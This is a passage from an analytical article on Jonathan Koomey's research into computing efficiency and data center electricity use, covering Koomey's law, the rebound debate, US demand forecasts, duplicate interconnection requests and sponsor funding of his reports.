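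None of them expected the plateau to be permanent. Masanet, Koomey and their co-authors thought that known efficiency measures could offset one more doubling of computing after 2018, if companies and governments kept pushing for them. Masanet and Lei warned that demand, especially from AI, might outpace efficiency after that. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centers' electricity use started rising quickly again after 2018.

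### Koomey's law

The efficiency gain came partly from how companies ran their data centers and partly from the computers themselves. Koomey had already studied the efficiency of computers over a much longer period. In 2011, he published *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* with Stephen Berard of Microsoft, Marla Sanchez of Carnegie Mellon University and Henry Wong of Intel. They measured efficiency as the number of computations a machine performs per kilowatt-hour at full output.

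The data covered six decades of computers, from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer of the mid-1940s, through machines built from separate transistors, to modern PCs. Over that period, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. By 2000, efficiency had improved by a factor of more than ten billion since ENIAC, according to DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016).

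Computers became faster and more efficient together, for largely the same reasons. Koomey told MIT Technology Review in 2011 (*A New and Improved Moore's Law*) that engineers make computers faster by shrinking components and lowering their capacitance, the amount of charge a component holds at a given voltage. Both changes also save energy. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage.

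If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and its voltage, the capacitance halves and the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit on the chip, and each can switch twice as fast, so the chip does eight times the work on the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

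In the early 2000s, engineers became unable to lower the voltage each time they shrank transistors, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per switch.

In the original paper, Koomey had not analyzed the years after 2000 separately. The trend line fit the data so well over ten orders of magnitude that it hid a slowdown near the end. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that when he re-analyzed the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. AMD's figures for its own processors from 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the new line. He published the revision in 2016 with Samuel Naffziger, an AMD engineer. Doubling every 1.57 years multiplies efficiency by about 83 in a decade, compared with about 14 for doubling every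 2.6 years.

Computing can also improve without smaller transistors. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, lists specialized chips, better algorithms and better software as ways to do this. It cites a study in which such changes improved one matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI, by a factor of 60,000. That example started from a simple program in a slow programming language, so most commercial software has far less to gain.

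Koomey's law describes efficiency at full output, but most computers rarely run at full output. Laptops are mostly idle or asleep, so their yearly electricity use depends more on the power they draw in those states. Koomey and Naffziger therefore proposed a second measure, "typical-use" efficiency, and found that it was improving faster than efficiency at full output. AMD set a public target on this measure and reported in 2020 that its laptop processors had improved 31.7-fold since 2014, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had met its goal. Servers that are busy all day benefit much less from these gains.

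### From efficiency to electricity use

The law also leaves out how much computing people do. To get from efficiency to electricity use, Koomey and colleagues combine it with service demand, the amount of computing that users ask for. The relation follows from the units:

*electricity per year = computations per year ÷ computations per kilowatt-hour*

If computing grows by a factor *G* over *t* years while efficiency doubles every *T* years, electricity use changes by a factor of *G* ÷ 2^(*t*/*T*). If computing grows tenfold in five years, the old doubling time of 1.57 years raises efficiency 9.1-fold, and electricity use increases by 10%. With the slower doubling time of 2.6 years, efficiency rises 3.8-fold, and electricity use increases by about 160%.

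By the same relation, computing could grow about 56% a year without using more electricity at the old rate of efficiency improvement, but only 31% a year at the new rate.

This is an identity, so it is always true, but people can easily put the wrong numbers into it. It requires the average efficiency of all machines in use, including the effects of idle time, old servers and cooling. Koomey's law describes the efficiency of machines at full load, which can change at a different rate. From 2010 to 2018, compute instances grew 6.5-fold and electricity use grew 6%, so efficiency per instance improved about sixfold, doubling roughly every three years. This is only a rough check on the law because the amount of computing per instance can vary. If a typical instance did more computing in 2018 than in 2010, computations per kilowatt-hour improved by more than that.

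### Does efficiency increase electricity use?

The calculation above assumes that demand doesn't depend on efficiency, which many people dispute. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this effect rebound, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total use. If the Jevons paradox applies to computing, better chips will increase electricity use.

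Koomey and colleagues reply that this misunderstands why people buy more computing. People do so when its total cost falls relative to its benefits, and electricity is only part of that cost. New machines also replace older ones, which saves some energy. Koomey and colleagues conclude that efficiency gains don't generally have to increase the use of either energy or computing. The chipmaker NVIDIA paid for their report and would benefit if people believed this conclusion, so it makes sense to test the argument separately.

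Suppose electricity makes up 20% of the cost of computing, and a new chip halves the electricity used per computation without changing anything else. The total cost per computation falls by 10%. Electricity use would rise only if customers responded to a 10% price cut by more than doubling the computing they buy, which seems very unlikely. The reply is therefore a convincing answer to the claim that greater efficiency always increases electricity use. The plateau after 2010 also counts against that claim, because efficiency rose quickly for eight years while electricity use hardly changed.

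But as Koomey's own work on transistors shows, the advances that save energy usually make computing faster and cheaper too. If a new generation of chips halves both the total cost of a computation and the electricity it uses, customers only have to buy twice as much computing to cancel the saving. Koomey would call this technological change rather than rebound, and that may well be the better description, but a utility would need the same power plants in either case.

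The 2016 study's estimate that 600 TWh was saved has the same problem. It assumes that people would have used just as much computing even if it had stayed more expensive to run. Some presumably would have used less, in which case the true saving was smaller.

The reply is weakest where electricity is scarce. If a data center has a fixed grid connection and more customers than it can serve, its owner will probably use chips that are twice as efficient to sell twice as much computing with the same amount of electricity. Electricity's share of the owner's costs is then a poor measure of what efficiency is worth.

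Koomey and colleagues concede that AI has so far followed this pattern. Larger models performed better, so researchers used all their efficiency gains to increase performance, and electricity use rose. They expect companies to focus more on cost as AI becomes a business, but they leave open whether ever larger models will be worth the money.

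## His work on AI's electricity demand

Koomey wrote about AI's energy use with Amy Luers, Eric Masanet and others in *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?*, which *Nature* published in April 2024. That August he, Masanet and Nuoa Lei argued in the journal *Joule* that analysts lacked the figures they needed to model AI data centers from the bottom up. The article's summary, reprinted in *Our new article in Joule* (Koomey, 2024), gives cryptocurrency mining as a warning. Mining's electricity use grew moderately for years and then rose fast, while analysts struggled to explain the growth to policymakers. Koomey and his coauthors thought AI data centers could grow much more than mining had, so he wasn't treating AI as a simple repeat of the false alarm of 1999.

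Even the figures for past years were poor. In October 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the electricity used by the world's data centers in 2022 at 240 to 340 TWh, and Koomey and colleagues could not work out how it had arrived at that range. Koomey told Latitude Media in 2025 that market research firms keep much of the data private and release the rest two or three years late, a long delay in an industry growing this quickly.

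He also co-wrote LBNL's December 2024 report to Congress. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018, more than the 2016 study had projected for 2020. By 2023 the centers used 176 TWh, or 4.4% of US electricity. The main cause of the growth was the spread of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and that companies use to train and run AI models. The report's projection for 2028 ranged from 325 to 580 TWh, depending on how many GPUs companies install, how hard they run them and how they cool them.

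This growth is hard to see in the national statistics. The report's percentages imply that the country used about 4,000 TWh in both 2018 and 2023. If data centers added 100 TWh, all other use must have fallen by the same amount, about 2.5%. Koomey called this an unresolved tension in the same interview. Other uses may have become more efficient, but nobody had shown that they had.

### The 2025 report

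In February 2025, Koomey, Schmidt and Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center used national and utility data to check headlines about "explosive" electricity demand. US electricity use had grown only 0.3% a year from 2014 to 2023, and fell slightly in 2023. Sales to businesses and factories, the categories that should include new data centers, also fell slightly that year. The results hardly changed when they corrected for weather and rooftop solar.

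They then checked past demand forecasts, which utilities and grid operators file with a federal regulator, against what happened. Their sample of 14 utilities and grid operators covered about three-quarters of US generation. Generation rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and the forecasts were usually too high. The 2023 forecasts showed much faster growth than earlier ones. Together they showed a 26% rise by 2033, or about 2.4% a year, and Georgia Power expected 75%.

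The utilities' forecast has been fairly accurate so far, although a record of forecasting too high is a good reason to doubt a new forecast. Koomey reports that US electricity use rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, which averages almost exactly the rate the utilities had predicted. He accepts that demand is growing again and attributes the growth partly to data centers, along with electrification and general economic activity. He also cautions that two years don't make a trend. Still, the title of *The Era of Flat Power Demand Is Over*, a 2023 study by the consultancy Grid Strategies, turned out to be right, although the 2025 report had listed the study among the publications that fed fears of a power crisis.

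The report's best-known number is meant to put data centers' electricity use in proportion. The report combines a scenario in which Americans switch quickly to electric cars and electric heating with the highest data center projection from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. Data centers then account for 25% of the growth in US electricity use from 2020 to 2030, and for about 8% of all use in 2030. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, gives EPRI's figure as 9%. The report's share is probably lower because total electricity use is larger in the electrification scenario.

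Koomey and colleagues call this a bounding comparison, but it doesn't put an upper limit on data centers' share of growth in electricity demand, because it combines high growth in data centers with high growth in everything else. At a 25% share, other uses grow three times as much as data centers. If only half of that other growth happens, data centers' share rises to 40%.

Koomey also misstated the result in his blog summary of the report, writing that data centers will account for "at most 25% of electricity demand by 2030", three times the report's figure. He evidently meant a quarter of the growth in demand, since the same sentence goes on to mention "new load". The slip is small, but the bad statistics in *Sorry, Wrong Number* began with dropped qualifications like this one.

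### Duplicate requests and inflated forecasts

In March 2026 Koomey and Schmidt published a guide for regulators with GridLab, a nonprofit that gives technical advice on the grid. In *New report out today*, Koomey (2026) summarizes its advice that regulators examine the assumptions behind forecasts of steep demand growth in their own region and watch for inflated or duplicate interconnection requests, which are applications to connect a new customer or plant to the grid.

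Duplicates arise because developers shop around among utilities. If a company asks four utilities to connect one 500-megawatt data center and each includes it in its load forecast, the forecasts add up to 2,000 megawatts for a building that will use at most 500. Only a national or regional register could identify the duplicates, and the 2025 report found that no public one existed.

Koomey returned to the problem in a talk to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association on 27 August 2026. According to his slides, utilities have an incentive to expect growth because they earn money on new investment and sales, and because a blackout is worse for them than an unneeded power plant that customers pay for. Technology companies want capacity reserved in case they decide to build. He quoted James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, who thought the queues of requests might be three to five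 times too large.

Ohio provides some evidence for this. After the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter terms on data center applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Some of the projects that left the queue may have been real ones that moved to another state, so the drop doesn't measure duplicates exactly. The remaining 13 gigawatts is also a lot for one utility.

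But an inflated queue doesn't make a forecast wrong by the same factor, because many utilities already discount the requests they receive. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) added up the forecasts and found 166 gigawatts of growth in peak demand by 2030, up from 64 in the previous year's forecasts. It linked about 90 gigawatts to data centers and judged that figure about 25 gigawatts too high. That is a serious overestimate, but well short of the factor of three to five that Burke suggested for the queues. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, also found an upward bias and traced it to the way developers do business. Levy (2025) reported that by November 2025 regulators and lawmakers were asking whether they could trust the forecasts at all.

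Utilities can't wait for better information, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build. Overestimating and underestimating demand have both caused harm. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a public power agency in Washington State started five nuclear plants in the 1970s because demand had been growing 7% a year, finished one, and failed to repay $2.25 billion in bonds. In August 2020, demand in California rose above planning targets during a heat wave, and nearly half a million people lost power.

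Koomey's answer is to move the risk to the data centers. He told Latitude Media that utilities should ask for money up front and sign contracts under which a customer pays for the power it reserved whether or not it uses it. Speculators will mostly refuse, so the terms also improve the forecast. State regulators are moving the same way. RMI's *Planners have tools to manage large load forecast uncertainty* describes a framework from their national association that includes checking old forecasts against outcomes, which Koomey had urged forecasters to do in 2003. (RMI is Rocky Mountain Institute, where he was once a senior fellow.)

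He also stressed in Ohio that the growth is local, so not every utility faces a surge. Of the state's four large utility areas, only AEP Ohio's had seen significant growth in recent years. Nationally, he named parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio as places where demand was growing. Utilities there can still run out of capacity even if average growth across the country is low.

### Is the conventional forecast too high?

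In Ohio, Koomey said that nobody has any idea how much electricity AI will use even a few years from now. He calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts can't assign reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes. He also said that the conventional forecasts are probably at the high end of the range, which doesn't fit easily with his first claim because it is itself a rough statement of probability. The second claim might still be right, but it needs its own evidence, and the best evidence since 2025 mostly counts against it.

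LBNL updated its estimates in June 2026, this time without Koomey as an author. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and projected that they would use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. The table compares this projection with others. The shares for the IEA and EPRI assume LBNL's US total for 2030, about 5,500 TWh.

| Projection for 2030 | TWh | Share of US electricity |
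|---|---|---|
| Koomey and colleagues' high case (2025) | | about 8% |
| IEA (2025) | about 430 | about 8% |
| EPRI (2026) | 390 to 800 | 7% to 15% |
| LBNL, lowest case (2026) | 521 | 9.5% |
| LBNL, reference case (2026) | 649 | 11.8% |
| LBNL, highest case (2026) | 843 | 15.3% |

The projection that Koomey presented as extremely high in early 2025 is now close to the bottom of the range. It is below even LBNL's lowest case, which assumes fewer chips, shorter chip lifetimes and less busy servers. LBNL also estimates that electricity use grew 22% in 2025 and will grow 29% in 2026, to about 300 TWh, or roughly 7% of US electricity.

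The claim about growth has weakened too. LBNL expects data centers to account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030. That figure relies on a forecast that all other uses will grow by 24% in six years, which would be remarkable after two decades of almost no growth. If other uses grow half as much, data centers' share would be about 50%. LBNL estimates that data centers accounted for just over a quarter of national growth in 2024 and more than 40% in 2025. Development Docket (2026), a news site, reports that the IEA likewise considers them the largest single driver.

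Duplicate requests can't explain these numbers, because LBNL counts equipment, not planned projects. But Koomey also complained to Latitude Media that forecasters treat Nvidia's sales plans as a prediction, and that objection does apply. LBNL relies on IDC's forecasts of chip shipments, which Shehabi and colleagues say are uncertain beyond the horizon for orders, six months to two years. They also assume no technological breakthrough and no shortage of power. Actual electricity use could therefore fall below their lowest case, and would fall well below it if AI spending collapsed.

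The update also lowered the estimates of electricity use in recent years. Companies had received fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than analysts first thought, and industry experts said that the servers answering users' requests are busy perhaps 20% of the time, rather than the 40% assumed in the earlier report. This fits Koomey's view that people tend to overestimate computing's electricity use, although the correction was small.

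Koomey's more hopeful argument was that the industry had responded to the fast growth of the early 2000s by working on efficiency, and that it was reasonable to expect something similar with AI. As an example of what people can do under pressure, he described supercomputer designers at LBNL who asked for 40 megawatts. The director refused, and they came back with a machine that needed 16 or 18.

Shayle Kann, who interviewed him for Latitude Media, objected that part of the earlier saving came from moving work into hyperscale data centers, which companies can do only once. LBNL's figures support this objection. In data centers that serve AI, cooling and power losses add only 14.5% to the electricity the computers use, so eliminating them would save less than 13% of the total. Any new plateau has to come mainly from better chips and software, or from servers that spend less time idle.

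Growth in data centers' electricity use shows no sign of a lasting slowdown yet. The 2025 report said that growth as fast as that of 2000 to 2005, about 16% a year worldwide, was unlikely to last "for very long". By then, electricity use by American data centers had already grown 18% a year for five years. Growth slowed to 14% in 2024 but then sped up again. In *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026), Koomey and Masanet acknowledge that demand for AI is rising faster than efficiency, but say this could change.

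### Data, users and returns to scale

Most of the reasons Koomey gave in Ohio for expecting lower demand concern AI itself. He said that developers are running out of good training data, users are resisting AI, prices are below cost, and building bigger models may stop being worthwhile. He also listed one trend that would raise demand, the spread of AI agents that carry out long tasks and use much more computing.

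The doubts about data and scaling look weak at the end of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that the best model had set a record on its index of AI capabilities and was ahead of the earlier trend, so a shortage of good data has not stopped progress. Ever larger models may not be the cause, since better training methods can also raise scores, and might eventually reduce the need for electricity. But for now developers are buying more hardware. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026).

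Koomey often points out that spending is an imperfect guide to electricity use. LBNL found that forecasts of chip revenue had risen while forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, because companies are buying fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Scaling electricity use with revenue would therefore give too high an estimate. LBNL's projection is high even after allowing for this.

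His arguments about users and money are stronger. AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 64% of American adults held that view. Public dislike of AI can make it harder to get data centers approved, even if people keep using it. Investors have also begun to worry about financing and returns, and Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) described a sharp fall in technology shares. If investors stop funding AI, Koomey's low scenarios become much more plausible, and this seems to be the strongest remaining argument for them.

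### Who paid, and what outsiders can check

Nvidia paid for the 2025 report. In its acknowledgements, Koomey also disclosed funding from LBNL, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip design software, for other projects on data center electricity. Nvidia benefits if regulators worry less about data centers and the grid, but it hardly benefits from the report's suggestion that demand for AI may disappoint, so the funding doesn't explain his conclusions in any simple way.

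Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, paid for the two papers on water that Koomey published in 2026. The first, published in January, counted data centers cooled with treated municipal wastewater, and Amazon had the most, with 24. The second compared how much water large operators use on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, and Amazon Web Services used the least. Koomey states that he and his coauthors on the second paper "retained full analytical and editorial independence throughout".

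No evidence contradicts that statement, but a sponsor can also influence research by choosing the question. A count of sites favors companies with many sites. The second paper leaves out the water used to generate the electricity, and it compares companies that measure water differently, since some count all the water they take in and others count only what they lose. Koomey discloses both limits. Readers can check the first paper's count because it links to its sources. The second paper depends on the companies' self-reported figures.

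Some of his claims about electricity are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can verify the national growth rates using the workbook of government data that Koomey Analytics posts for download, and can compare the utilities' old forecasts with the outcomes in the federal filings. LBNL's estimates are harder to reproduce because they rest on shipment data that the laboratory gets from commercial firms. Nobody outside the utilities can count the duplicate requests. The first real test of his judgment that the common forecasts are too high will be how many of the chips now on order are installed and running by 2028.
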